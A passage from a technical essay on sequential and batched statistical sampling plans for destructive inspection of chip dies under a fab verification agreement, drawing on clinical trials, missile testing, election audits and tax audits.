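Suppose the inspector stops by test 89 and, if still undecided, applies the fixed plan's criterion, clearing anyone with four mismatches or fewer. The false-alarm probability rises from 3.0% to 4.2%, and the miss probability from 4.9% to 6.8%. The average number of dies tested falls to 51 for an honest operator, 36 for a cheat and 58 at a true mismatch rate of 5%. With the same maximum number of dies as the fixed plan, the inspector saves more than a third of the dies in honest inspections but misses nearly two more cheats in every hundred.

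If 6.8% is too high, the inspector can allow more tests. With a cap of 124 tests, and a rule that clears anyone who reaches it with five or fewer mismatches, the error rates are 4.3% and just under 5%, so both requirements hold. The average numbers of dies tested are 53.5 and 37.6. Both are slightly lower than for the SPRT without a cap, which is consistent with the theorem because the capped plan makes slightly more errors of each kind.

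A fixed plan requires 89 dies. The capped sequential plan meets the same error limits and can use as many as 124, but it uses fewer than 60 on average whether the operator is honest or cheating at the 10% rate. I expect most operators would prefer the sequential plan if they lose the same revenue on every die, but an operator that must reserve dies in advance has to reserve 124. Wojton and colleagues cite a US military handbook that gives the same advice for reliability tests, which is to plan the schedule and budget around the truncation point rather than the expected stopping point.

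### Small stocks

The calculation so far assumes a large stock. In a small one, each match is stronger evidence of honesty than the match before it.

Suppose the stock holds 100 dies and a cheat would have mislabelled eight of them. The laboratory's errors occur at the same rate under both hypotheses, so in a run of matches they cancel out of the likelihood ratio, leaving only the chance that the sample has avoided all eight mislabelled dies. The first match multiplies the ratio by 92/100, the second by 91/99, the third by 90/98, and so on. The product falls below 1/19 at the 30th match. In a large stock with the same 8% mislabelled, this takes 36 matches. A lot of 1,500 dies takes 35, so adjusting for the lot's finite size is hardly worthwhile there.

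Records that contain mismatches need more arithmetic, because the inspector doesn't know which mismatches came from mislabelled dies and which were innocent. The probability of such a record under cheating is an average over the possible numbers of mislabelled dies in the sample, each weighted by its hypergeometric probability. A computer can produce the whole stopping table in advance.

The limits don't change, because the argument that bounds the errors compares only the probabilities of whole records and doesn't assume that the draws are independent. Lai notes that the key property of the likelihood ratio also holds for dependent observations. The error bounds still require the inspector to draw the dies at random and calculate the probabilities correctly.

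### Missiles fired once a year

The US Army planned tests at least as costly as delayering. Each year it would fire a sample of its Pershing II missiles to check that they still worked. The firings would destroy the missiles, and the Army would not replace them. In *Pershing II Follow-On Test*, Willard (1984) worked with several statisticians to examine whether sequential analysis could reduce the number of firings. Willard found a design by Michael Woodroofe of the University of Michigan the most promising.

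Woodroofe started with a plan for 12 firings, in which four failures would show that the failure rate was above 15%. He first let this plan stop as soon as its outcome was certain, as in the last column of the table above. He then built a truncated SPRT with the same maximum. Wald's limits didn't fit such a short test well, so he adjusted the stopping points by trial and error until the error probabilities agreed with those of the original plan. Under the adjusted rule, six successes in a row ended the year's firings. The firings also ended if the first three all failed, or if a fourth failure occurred at any later point, with the conclusion that the failure rate was above 15%.

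At a true failure rate of 15%, the truncated SPRT needed 8.62 missiles on average, compared with 10.23 for the plan that stopped only when its outcome was certain. At a 5% failure rate the averages were 6.93 and 9.47. The chance of rejecting the missiles differed between the two plans by at most about one percentage point at any of the failure rates that Woodroofe calculated, so the saving cost almost nothing in reliability. (Both plans tolerated far larger errors than the fab example does. At a true failure rate of 40%, each would still have passed the missiles more than a fifth of the time.)

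An average saving doesn't by itself let an army buy fewer missiles, since any one year might still use all 12. Woodroofe therefore calculated the total over ten years. Firing 12 a year would require 120 missiles, but under the sequential rule the chance of needing more than 105 was at most 5.4%, whatever the true failure rates were. The Army preferred to fire missiles in groups of three, however, which Willard estimated would add six to ten missiles to the ten-year requirement. A fab agreement could similarly cap the total number of dies destroyed over many inspections, and this cap would be lower than the sum of the maximums for each inspection.

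Woodroofe also noted that a test with fewer observations gives a less accurate estimate of the failure rate, and the same holds for the mislabelled fraction of chips. The calculations were practical even then, since Willard did most of them on a programmable pocket calculator or a home computer. He also printed the programs, so either party to an agreement could have checked the stopping points.

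The study proposed methods and recommended applying them to the best available Pershing data, so it is not evidence of how such a rule works in service. Wojton and colleagues still considered sequential analysis underused in US defence testing 36 years later. They report that officials often fix the number of test runs early and write it into the formal plan. They also report that sequential rules are hard to use when those involved disagree about how to score a test, or when scoring takes longer than the scheduled time between tests.

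## The case for testing in batches

When 2% of honest dies come back as mismatches, Wald's rule needs about 55 results to clear an honest operator. The inspector has to wait for each result before sending the next die, so the inspection takes very long if each result takes days or weeks. Testing in batches shortens the inspection because the inspector waits only once for each round of dies.

Medical researchers faced the same problem in clinical trials. In *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, Pocock (1977) objected on ethical grounds to fixed sample sizes when patients join a trial over time, but he also considered sequential designs often impractical. He proposed dividing the patients into equal groups and deciding after each group whether to stop the trial.

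### Counting in turnarounds

The turnaround is the time from sending a die to the laboratory to receiving its result. If the laboratory can test all the dies in a round at the same time, each round takes one turnaround, however many dies it contains. This table applies that to the zero-mismatch plan of 29 dies, which assumes that the laboratory never errs.

| How the inspector sends the dies | Turnarounds, honest operator | Turnarounds, 10% mislabelled (average) | Dies, honest operator | Dies, 10% mislabelled (average) |
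|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 at once | 1 | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| 15, then 14 | 2 | 1.2 | 29 | 17.9 |
| 10, 10 and 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 29 | 14.6 |
| One at a time | 29 | 9.5 | 29 | 9.5 |

With batches of 10, 10 and 9, the inspector always sends the first ten dies, and sends each later batch only if every die so far has matched. If the operator has mislabelled 10% of the stock, the second batch goes out with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, and the third with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. The average number of rounds is therefore 1 + 0.35 + 0.12, or about 1.5, and the average number of dies is 10 + 10 × 0.35 + 9 × 0.12, or about 14.6.

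When an operator is cheating, testing in three batches saves most of the dies that testing one at a time would save, and takes about a sixth of the time. An honest operator still loses all 29 dies and waits three turnarounds instead of one. If one operator in ten cheats, three batches save an average of 1.4 dies per inspection and add 1.8 turnarounds, compared with a single batch. They also give the operator time between rounds to react to the inspector's requests. The saving doesn't justify these drawbacks, so an inspector with a perfectly reliable laboratory should usually send all 29 dies at once.

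If the laboratory has room for only ten dies at a time, however, the full sample takes three turnarounds anyway, so the inspector can stop after the first batch with a mismatch without having made the inspection any longer.

### Two rounds of fifty

Batches are much more attractive when an honest operator's dies sometimes mismatch. Suppose the requirements are the same as for Wald's rule, with a mismatch rate of 2% for an honest operator and 10% for a cheat, and both error probabilities at 5% or below. One plan that meets them uses at most two rounds of 50 dies. After the first round, the inspector clears an operator with at most one mismatch, sends another 50 dies if there are two or three, and raises an alarm if there are four or more. After the second round, the inspector clears an operator with at most four mismatches in all 100 dies.

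The probability of each error is the sum of the probabilities of the ways it can happen. A cheat has a 3.4% chance of showing at most one mismatch in the first 50 dies, a 0.9% chance of showing two in the first round and at most two in the second, and a 0.5% chance of showing three in the first round and at most one in the second. The total miss probability is 4.7%, which differs slightly from the sum of these figures because they are rounded. The same calculation at a 2% mismatch rate gives a false-alarm probability of 4.8%.

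| Plan | Average turnarounds, honest / cheat | Average dies, honest / cheat | Most dies possible | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 dies at once | 1 / 1 | 89 / 89 | 89 | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Two rounds of 50 | 1.25 / 1.22 | 62 / 61 | 100 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| SPRT, one at a time | 55 / 38 | 55 / 38 | no limit | 3.0% | 4.9% |

Compared with the fixed plan, testing in two rounds saves an honest operator 27 dies and adds an average of a quarter of a turnaround. Switching from two rounds to Wald's rule would save only about eight more dies and add more than 50 turnarounds. If the operator is cheating, Wald's rule saves another 23 dies, but this may matter less because the dies belong to the party that broke the agreement.

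The two-round plan can even use fewer dies than Wald's rule. At a true mismatch rate of 5%, which lies between the two hypotheses, it needs 74 dies on average, compared with 77 for Wald's rule. This doesn't contradict Wald and Wolfowitz, whose theorem covers only the 2% and 10% rates. Pocock likewise gave an example in which a group design was statistically superior to a standard sequential one.

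### Why each look needs a stricter limit

An inspector can't get these savings by repeating a test designed to be run once, because each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. Innocent mismatches sometimes cluster by chance. In a fixed plan, a cluster triggers an alarm only if it is still large enough when all the results are in. With five looks, it can trigger one at any of them, including the early looks, when a few mismatched dies make up much of the sample.

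A test with a 5% false-alarm probability when used once has a 14.2% chance of at least one false alarm when used at five equally spaced looks, according to course slides from the University of Washington (2023). This is lower than the 22.6% (1 − 0.95^5) for five independent looks because each look includes all the earlier results. With an unlimited number of looks, the false-alarm probability approaches 100%.

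Group sequential limits restore the 5% false-alarm rate by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares the usual limits for five looks. Each limit is given as a p-value, the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if nothing is wrong. Pocock's limits require a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. The O'Brien and Fleming limits are extremely strict at first and relax to about 0.04 at the final look. The Peto limits require 0.001 at the first four looks and 0.05 at the last.

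O'Brien and Fleming's pattern seems better suited to accusing a government, because an early alarm would rest on few dies and the parties would probably want overwhelming evidence. It also adds little to the maximum sample. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as a match or mismatch, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* finds that adding one early look with these limits raises the maximum from 500 per group to between 502 and 519. Pocock's limits give more chance of stopping early, but in a worked example with three looks in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, they need up to 15% more observations than a fixed plan.

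These limits assume a known number of evenly spaced looks. Lan and DeMets removed that restriction by treating the false-alarm probability as a budget. The parties agree on a function that states how much of it the inspector may have spent by the time any given share t of the planned results has come in, and each look's limit follows from the amount newly released. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the function that imitates Pocock's limits as

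α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

If the total allowed error probability is 5%, one function makes 3.1 percentage points of it available by the halfway mark, while the function that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's limits makes about 0.6 available. If a parcel is late and the laboratory reports 43 dies instead of 50, the inspector recalculates the limit for 43.

Clearing operators early has to count against a separate limit on the chance of a miss. The two-round plan assigns 3.4 of the limit's 4.7 percentage points to the first round, which is why so many honest operators are cleared in that round.

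Medicine took decades to adopt these methods. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, credit McPherson's two-page note with making the problem clear to doctors, using one small table of inflated error rates and another of corrected thresholds. Even so, most of the field did not settle on conservative limits until the late 1990s or early 2000s. A treaty annex could also consist of two small tables, but negotiators might need persuading that the numbers are necessary.

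### Dies still in the laboratory

If an inspector waits for all the results from one batch before sending the next, each decision to stop or continue takes into account every die sent so far. But the laboratory may sit idle between batches. If the inspector keeps it supplied, some dies will still be at the laboratory when the results reach the stopping limit, and their results will arrive after the decision to stop.

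Medical trials regularly recruit more patients than they need to reach a stopping limit. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that reached its limit when 174 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up. By the time recruitment stopped, 221 had joined. The investigators included all of them in the final analysis, and the estimated benefit barely changed. An inspector could recall dies that the laboratory had not yet opened, but any that it had started to delayer would be lost, and ignoring their results would be hard to justify.

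T. W. Anderson analysed the problem in 1964. According to Hampson and Jennison's *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (2013), he used Wald's rule to decide when to stop sampling and showed that the final decision should be based on the likelihood ratio of all the data, including the late results. He did not determine when it is best to stop.

Suppose the first 35 dies all match, which is enough for the SPRT to clear the operator, but five more are in the laboratory. If one of those five does not match, the likelihood ratio rises from about 1/20 to 1/5.5, which still favours honesty. If the final rule is to choose the better-supported hypothesis, the inspector should still clear the operator. Three of the five would have to mismatch to change that decision, which happens less than once in 100 such cases even when the operator is cheating.

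The late dies therefore usually add to the sample without changing the decision. Hampson and Jennison measured this effect using optimal designs for a trial that compares two treatments. They averaged the sample size over a range of true treatment effects and expressed the delay as a fraction, r, of the time needed to recruit the largest planned sample. With no delay, their designs save 23.5% of the sample a fixed design needs with two analyses, 29.6% with three and 33.7% with five. At r = 0.1, the saving with three analyses falls to 22.3%. At r = 0.25, about half of the original savings are gone. In an unfavourable case, delay can make a group sequential design less efficient than a fixed one (*Evaluating the impact of outcome delay*, 2023).

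For a fab, r would be 0.25 if the laboratory needed 40 days to take in all the dies at its normal pace and 10 days to report on each one. The inspector could avoid the loss by pausing between rounds, but the inspection would then take longer.

Late results are sometimes a useful check. Hampson and Jennison studied trials of an ineffective treatment that had stopped exactly on the limit for a positive result. With two analyses and r = 0.3, the late data reversed the mistaken conclusion 54% of the time. An inspector who has only just reached the alarm limit therefore has good reason to wait for results from any outstanding dies before announcing anything.

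Their finding that a delay in results has almost no effect on the time saved doesn't carry over to fabs. In an example based on a stroke trial, with 120 days between treating a patient and having usable data, a fixed design takes 484 days and a design that minimises time takes 360 on average, a saving of 124 days. With no delay, the saving would be 123 days. But the trial recruits one patient a day, and most of the saving comes from recruiting fewer patients. A fab inspector can collect 89 dies in one visit. If the laboratory has the capacity, the fixed plan is the fastest, and testing in rounds can save only dies.

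*On a Scheduling Problem in Sequential Analysis* (Ehrenfeld, 1970) weighs the costs of testing, waiting and wrong decisions to determine how many dies an inspector should send to the laboratory at a time. If the inspector uses Wald's stopping rule, the best policy resembles the way a shop restocks. For any current probability that the operator is honest, there is an ideal number of dies to have in the laboratory. The inspector sends enough to reach that number, or none if there are already more. Ehrenfeld also showed that the best stopping limits depend on how many results are outstanding, so Wald's fixed limits may not be optimal. His model assumes that the remaining wait for a result doesn't depend on how long the test has already been running. This is unlikely for delayering, which goes through a known number of layers, but the idea of a target number of dies in progress doesn't depend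 on that assumption.

### How election auditors sample in rounds

Election audits are probably the closest working example, because officials sample in rounds to check a declaration that may be false. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported result. The audit limits the chance of confirming a wrong result, whatever the true count. Auditors call this limit α, but it corresponds to the miss probability β in a fab inspection, because confirming a wrong result is like clearing a fab that cheated.

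*A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) notes that election officials auditing a sample of ballots may switch to a full hand count at any time, for example if the evidence stays too weak. A fab inspector has no such fallback, because testing every die would destroy the whole stock.

The best-known rule, BRAVO, is a version of Wald's test. It compares the reported result with a tie, the wrong outcome that is hardest to distinguish from it. If the reported winner had 75% of the vote, each ballot for that candidate multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. With a risk limit of 10%, the officials confirm the result once the ratio reaches 10.

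BRAVO needs the fewest ballots on average if officials check the ratio after every ballot. Most officials draw many ballots before they check. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with rounds of 20. The ratio reaches its limit at ballot 22 but is below it again after 40 ballots and after 60. Officials who check only at the end of each round don't stop until ballot 80. They could instead record the order of the ballots and stop after the second round, because the ratio had reached its limit earlier. This keeps the risk limit, but it takes more bookkeeping and discards the evidence from the last 18 ballots.

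Zagórski and colleagues propose Minerva, a rule for whole rounds. Suppose the first round has 50 ballots, of which 32 are for the reported winner. BRAVO divides the probability of exactly 32 under the reported result by its probability under a tie and gets 1.65, far below the 10 needed to confirm the result. Minerva uses the probabilities of 32 or more, which are 97.1% under the reported result and 3.25% under a tie, and gets about 30. In this round, Minerva requires at least 31 ballots for the winner to confirm the result, and BRAVO requires at least 34.

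The more generous ratio is safe because Minerva keeps the probability of confirming a tied election in each round as a whole to at most 10% of the probability of confirming a correctly reported one. The probabilities of confirming a correct result add up to at most 1 over all the rounds, so the total probability of confirming a tied election can't exceed 10%.

Zagórski and colleagues calculated how many ballots each state would have needed after the 2016 US presidential election to have a 90% chance of finishing in one round. Athena, the slightly stricter version of Minerva they used, needed about half as many ballots as BRAVO when BRAVO was checked at the end of the round, and 15–29% fewer when BRAVO was checked in ballot order. Minerva and BRAVO are identical when each round is one ballot. In later simulations reported in *PROVIDENCE* (2022), Minerva still needed fewer ballots than BRAVO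 over several rounds, though its advantage depended on the size of the rounds.

The two-round plan for chips uses the same idea. One mismatch in 50 dies gives a likelihood ratio of about 1/13, which is above Wald's lower limit of 1/19, so the operator would not yet be cleared. But a cheat has at most one mismatch in 3.4% of cases and an honest operator in 73.6%, a ratio of about 1/22, which is low enough to clear the operator under the rule for whole rounds. After 50 dies, this rule clears 74% of honest operators, while Wald's limit clears 36% if applied only at the end of the round and 49% if applied in the order of the draw.

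Minerva confirms the reported result with 31 ballots out of 50, even though that exact count is nearly twice as likely in a tie than under the reported result. Athena avoids this by also requiring that the count be at least as likely under the reported result as in a tie. The plan for chips has a similar problem in its second round, where five mismatches in 100 dies raise an alarm although they are about equally likely under honesty and cheating. An operator would surely object to such an alarm. To require stronger evidence, the parties would have to accept more misses or test more dies.

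### When the looks are unplanned

Minerva's proof holds only if officials fix the size of every round before the audit begins. Lan and DeMets allow more freedom, provided the results do not influence the timing. Hampson and Jennison warn that their version does not permit changing the schedule in response to data close to a limit. In a fab inspection, a minister might well demand an early answer after hearing of two mismatches, or the laboratory might offer ten extra tests when the evidence is nearly sufficient.

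Test martingales keep the error guarantee in these cases by treating the test as a series of bets. To test whether an operator is cheating, the inspector starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each result at odds that would be fair if 10% of dies mismatched. If the operator is cheating at that level, no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) explains that, by Ville's inequality, the chance that such a stake ever exceeds a given multiple of its starting value is at most one divided by that multiple. An inspector who clears the operator only when the stake reaches 20 will therefore miss at most 5% of such cheats, however many times the inspector looks at the results and whether or not those looks were planned.

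If the inspector bets on the assumption that honest dies mismatch 2% of the time, a match multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.90, or 1.089, and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. The stake reaches 20 after 36 matches in a row. This is the inverse of Wald's likelihood ratio, with a slightly stricter limit. The martingale is more general because the inspector may change the bet as results come in, as long as each bet is fixed before its result is known. A separate stake, with odds that would be fair if the operator were honest, limits false alarms in the same way.

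The ALPHA method applies this to ballots drawn without replacement, which is also how an inspector draws dies. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) describes its two inputs as the average the remaining ballots would have if the reported result were only just wrong, and the auditor's guess at what the next ballot will show. A better guess reduces the number of ballots the auditor has to check, and the risk limit still holds if the guess is bad.

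With the same stock of 100 dies, 10 of them mislabelled, and a perfect laboratory, an inspector who guesses that no dies are mislabelled multiplies the stake by 100/90 after the first match, by 99/89 after the second, and so on. The stake passes 20 at the 25th match, and the fixed plan also needs 25 dies for this stock. One mismatch would reduce the stake to zero, so with an imperfect laboratory the inspector should guess a small positive rate. Laboratory errors also distinguish chip inspections from election audits, for which *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* assumes that auditors read every vote correctly.

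*RiLACS* (2021) uses the same bets to estimate the mismatch rate as well as test it. The inspector bets a separate stake against each possible rate and rules out a rate once its stake grows large enough. The remaining rates form a range that is valid whenever the inspector stops, which would help governments that want to know how large a violation is and not only that one exists.

This freedom requires more dies. After a round of 50 dies, read in the order they were drawn, the martingale clears 48% of honest operators, compared with 74% under the two-round plan. Parties who trust the laboratory to keep to a schedule would do better with planned rounds. If they expect lost parcels or political pressure for early answers, the martingale may be worth the extra dies, but they have to choose it before the first results arrive.

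## The case for letting early results choose the next chips

In the plans described so far, the inspector draws every die at random from the whole stock and puts it through the same test. The results affect only when testing stops. But an inspector who finds two mismatches on one wafer would surely want to test more dies from that wafer. A steered plan allows this, and it also lets the inspector act on other grounds for suspicion and change how the laboratory examines the next die.

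The statistician Herman Chernoff founded the theory of such plans in 1959 with *Sequential Design of Experiments*. He had in mind a scientist who starts with tentative experiments and uses the impression they give to design more informative ones.

### Chernoff's rule

In the example where 2% of honest dies mismatch, each test on an honest operator's dies lowers the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by 0.0513 on average. Statisticians call this figure the test's information number. The larger it is, the faster the test separates the true hypothesis from a rival. An inspector choosing among several tests would want the one with the largest number, but the number depends on which hypothesis is true, and a test that separates it quickly from one rival may not separate it from another at all.

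*A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) describes Chernoff's solution as a game against Nature. After each result, the inspector finds the hypothesis that best explains the results so far and assumes for now that it is true. Nature then picks the hardest rival to rule out among those that would lead to the opposite decision. The inspector chooses the test, or random mixture of tests, that gives the most information against that rival. Testing stops when the leading hypothesis is sufficiently more likely than its strongest competitor.

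Meeter and his co-authors simulated the search for one coin that lands heads 45% of the time among others that land heads 50% of the time. With three coins, Chernoff's rule needed 1,518 tosses on average, while picking a coin at random for each toss needed 2,695. With twelve coins, the averages were 6,060 and 24,206. Using early results to choose the next sample seems to help most when there are many places to look, as there would be in a fab with dozens of lots.

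The rule can also choose between methods. When tests differ in price, Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, divides each test's information by its cost. Suppose a laboratory could scan only a chip's security module, and that this scan would recognise half of the mislabelled dies. The mismatch rates would then be 2% for an honest operator and 6% for a cheat, instead of 2% and 10%. For an honest operator, the information number would fall from 0.0513 to 0.0189. The partial scan would therefore give more information for the money if it cost less than about 37% of a full one, but it could never rule out changes outside the module.

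Chernoff proved that his rule is close to the best possible when tests are very cheap compared with a wrong decision. Delayering is expensive, so the proof is little assurance to a fab inspector. The rule is weakest in the first few tests, because it treats a leading hypothesis based on three results the same as one based on three hundred. In another three-coin problem, Meeter and colleagues found that Chernoff's rule needed 201 tosses on average, while a method by Box and Hill needed 140. Changing Chernoff's rule slightly, to toss the coin that was currently the strongest rival, reduced its average to 115.

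Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, address this early weakness with a two-phase plan. The inspector starts with a mixture of tests that together can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, and switches to Chernoff's rule only once one hypothesis has reached a set level of confidence. This also removes Chernoff's assumption that each test can distinguish every pair by itself, which a fab inspector could not have met because a die from one lot may give no information about another lot. The first phase has a drawback, though, and *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) shows that a two-phase plan from the 2013 paper can do worse than Chernoff's rule.

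Inspectors can use early results to choose the next dies in batches rather than one at a time. Chernoff describes a simplification by Kiefer and Sacks in which a large first sample provides an estimate and a second sample concentrates on the most informative tests. This would suit a laboratory that works in rounds.

### Two groups of wafers

Suppose the stock is split into two equal groups of wafers, A and B, and the inspector suspects A because its lots used more electricity than the declared product should need. The inspector still aims to catch a violation in which 10% of all dies in the stock are mislabelled. If the operator put all the mislabelled dies in A, they make up 20% of that group.

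With a perfect laboratory, the inspector could test 15 random dies from A and then 14 from B, stopping at the first mismatch. If the suspicion is right, this takes 5.3 dies on average, compared with 9.5 when the inspector draws from the whole stock. If all the mislabelled dies are in B, it takes 19.8. Starting with A therefore saves dies on average only if the suspicion is right more than about seven times in ten.

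An honest operator still loses all 29 dies, because the inspector has to allow for mislabelled dies spread evenly over both groups. The inspector also can't shift many tests from B to A, because with 20 dies from A and nine from B, an operator who hid all the mislabelled dies in B would escape detection 13% of the time.

Letting early results choose the next dies can help more when the laboratory makes errors. Suppose that 2% of honest dies mismatch, and that a cheat's dies mismatch 18% of the time in either group A or group B and 2% of the time in the other, which averages 10% over the stock as before. While honesty is the leading hypothesis, a die from A has an information number of 0.131 against cheating in A and zero against cheating in B, and the reverse holds for a die from B. Chernoff's rule therefore divides the tests equally between the groups. If mismatches make cheating in A the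 leading hypothesis, the rule takes dies only from A. Each die then has an information number of 0.249, about three times that of a die drawn from the whole stock.

A simpler plan is to run Wald's test on group A first and move to group B only if A passes. An inspector could write this plan into an agreement. The test distinguishes a mismatch rate of 2% from one of 18%, with limits set for a 2.5% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate in each group. A group with no mismatches passes after 17 dies, and a group with one mismatch passes after 30. Two mismatches in the first six dies raise an alarm.

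| Where the mislabelled dies are | Average dies, whole stock | Average dies, A first | Chance of clearing, whole stock | Chance of clearing, A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 55 | 45 | 97% | 97% |
| All in A | 38 | 17 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| All in B | 38 | 39 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Spread evenly | 38 | 41 | 4.9% | 12% |

A correct suspicion saves 21 dies compared with Wald's test on the whole stock, and a wrong one requires almost no extra dies. This comparison overstates the value of the suspicion, because much of the saving comes from testing the groups separately. An inspector who tossed a coin to decide which group to test first would need 28 dies on average to catch a cheat who used only one group. Compared with that, a correct suspicion saves about 11 dies and a wrong one requires about 11 more.

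The last row shows the main drawback. If the operator spreads the mislabelled dies evenly, both groups mismatch 10% of the time, which lies between the two rates the test compares. The operator then escapes detection in 12% of inspections instead of 5%. An operator who knew the plan would probably do this. The inspector could set stricter limits for each group, but that would reduce the saving.

### Screening before destruction

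Every test in that example destroys a die. An inspector could check far more dies with a cheap test that leaves them intact, then delayer only those that look odd and a small random sample of the rest.

Infrared light may provide such a test. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, photographed chips through their backs with lightly modified digital cameras. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, to which ordinary camera sensors are still somewhat sensitive. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the metal nearest the transistors and returns to the camera.

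The method works only if the back of the chip is exposed. This is true of many modern packages, and of bare dies. (Huang calculates that 0.3 millimetres of silicon passes about 10% of the light at 1,000 nanometres. An unthinned 300-millimetre wafer is more than twice as thick, so it would need stronger light, longer exposures or a slightly longer wavelength.)

Each pixel in Huang's images covers 1.1 to 1.9 microns, which is fine enough to count the large blocks on a chip, such as memories and data converters. Huang expects to be able to measure a memory's size to within a few rows or columns, even on the most advanced chips. A single logic gate is too small to see, since even in an older 28-nanometre process it is about 0.8 microns tall. An inspector could probably use these images to tell an AI accelerator from a phone processor, but could not see that someone had disconnected one wire in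 a logging circuit.

Huang proposes to cover part of this gap with chips that test themselves. A chip could compute a checksum from its own internal state, and the checksum would be designed so that any circuit able to fake it would be large enough to show up in infrared. A fab agreement could use this method only if the chip were designed for inspection in advance.

Adato, Uyar and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Mapping of Digital Integrated Circuit Logic Gates via Multi-Spectral Backside Imaging*, suggest another way around the limit. Each type of gate reflects wavelengths and polarisations of light differently, so a few blurred images together might identify a gate that no single image can resolve. In their simulations, about five images distinguished six types of gate with nearly 90% accuracy, and they estimate that mapping a whole chip would take minutes. But at that accuracy, a chip with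 a million gates would produce about 100,000 wrong identifications. The method might show that a chip is a different product, but it couldn't pick out a handful of altered gates among the errors.

### How the screen's misses limit the plan

A screen is most valuable against small violations. Suppose 0.5% of a large stock is mislabelled, and a screen flags 80% of mislabelled dies and 2% of correctly labelled ones. If the inspector screens 1,000 random dies, the screen will flag about 24, of which about four are mislabelled. Delayering all the flagged dies in a laboratory that makes no errors gives a 98% chance of catching the operator. Without the screen, the inspector would have to delayer 598 random dies for a 95% chance.

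The screen's misses do little harm here because they are independent from die to die, as they might be if dust or poor focus caused them. Even if the screen flagged only half of the mislabelled dies, the chance of catching the operator would be 92%.

Misses that affect all the mislabelled dies together are much more dangerous. Those dies usually come from the same masks, so they share an alteration, and the screen may miss it in every one. If there is a 20% chance of this, an inspector who delayers only flagged dies has a miss probability of at least 20%, however many dies are screened. If 10% of the stock is mislabelled, also delayering n random dies that passed the screen multiplies this 20% by 0.9^n. The next table shows the n needed to reduce the overall miss probability to 5%, assuming that the inspector always catches an alteration the screen can detect.

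| Chance that the screen cannot see the alteration | Random dies to delayer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 22 |
| 100% | 29 |

An operator who knows how the screen works will choose an alteration it can't detect. The last row is therefore the safest to plan for, and it requires the same 29 dies as a plan with no screen. Screening gives the inspector a good chance of catching small, detectable violations, but it doesn't reduce the number of random dies needed to clear an operator.

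### What hand-picked dies can prove

The main objection to steering is that inspectors cannot treat results from hand-picked dies as a random sample. In the screening example, about four of the 24 delayed dies (17%) mismatch, although only 0.5% of the stock is mislabelled. Clean results can mislead just as badly, because 100 matches from a lot that the operator left alone give no information about the other lots.

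The inspector can use early results to choose which group to sample next and still avoid the problem by drawing at random within each group and counting each group's results separately, as in the two-group plan. Test martingales also remain valid when the source of the next die depends on earlier results. The objection applies to dies that the inspector selects because they look suspicious.

Tax inspectors face the same difficulty. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain that the US Internal Revenue Service runs two separate kinds of audit. It audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it audits other returns because they look likely to be wrong. It does not use the second kind to estimate under-reported individual income.

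Henderson and his co-authors used past audit data to simulate the agency merging the two. When they always picked the returns with the highest predicted under-reporting and estimated the total from a model, the estimate was substantially biased. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee that it was gone.

A fab inspector could separate random tests from those steered by earlier results, as the agency does. The decision to clear would rest only on a random core of 29 dies, and the steered tests could only add reasons for an alarm. This is safe if the laboratory never errs, because one mislabelled die proves a violation however the inspector found it.

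If the laboratory can make errors, the steered dies need a separate alarm limit, and the core has to grow as in the earlier plans. In the screening example, an honest operator would have about 20 flagged dies. If each has a 2% chance of a false mismatch, the chance of at least one is 33%. Requiring three mismatches for an alarm reduces the chance of a false alarm to 0.7%, but it also lowers the chance of catching the 0.5% violation from 98% to about 80%. The actual false-alarm rate could be higher, because dirt or damage that causes the screen to flag a die may also cause a laboratory error.

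The other reply is to keep some randomness in the choice of suspicious dies and correct for it afterwards. If the inspector knows each die's probability of entering the sample, dividing each result by that probability and adding up the answers gives an unbiased estimate of the total. Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson estimation. Suppose the screen flags 200 dies in a stock of 10,000, and the inspector delayers a random 20 of them and a random ten of the other 9,800. Each flagged die in the sample stands for ten dies, and each unflagged one for 980. If five of the flagged dies in the sample are mismatches and none of the others are, the estimate is 50 mislabelled dies, or 0.5% of the stock.

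If just one unflagged die also mismatched, the estimate would rise to 1,030 dies, or 10.3%. The method is right on average but can be far off in a single inspection. Henderson and colleagues reduce this instability by setting a minimum probability of selection, which means using more tests on items that don't look suspicious.

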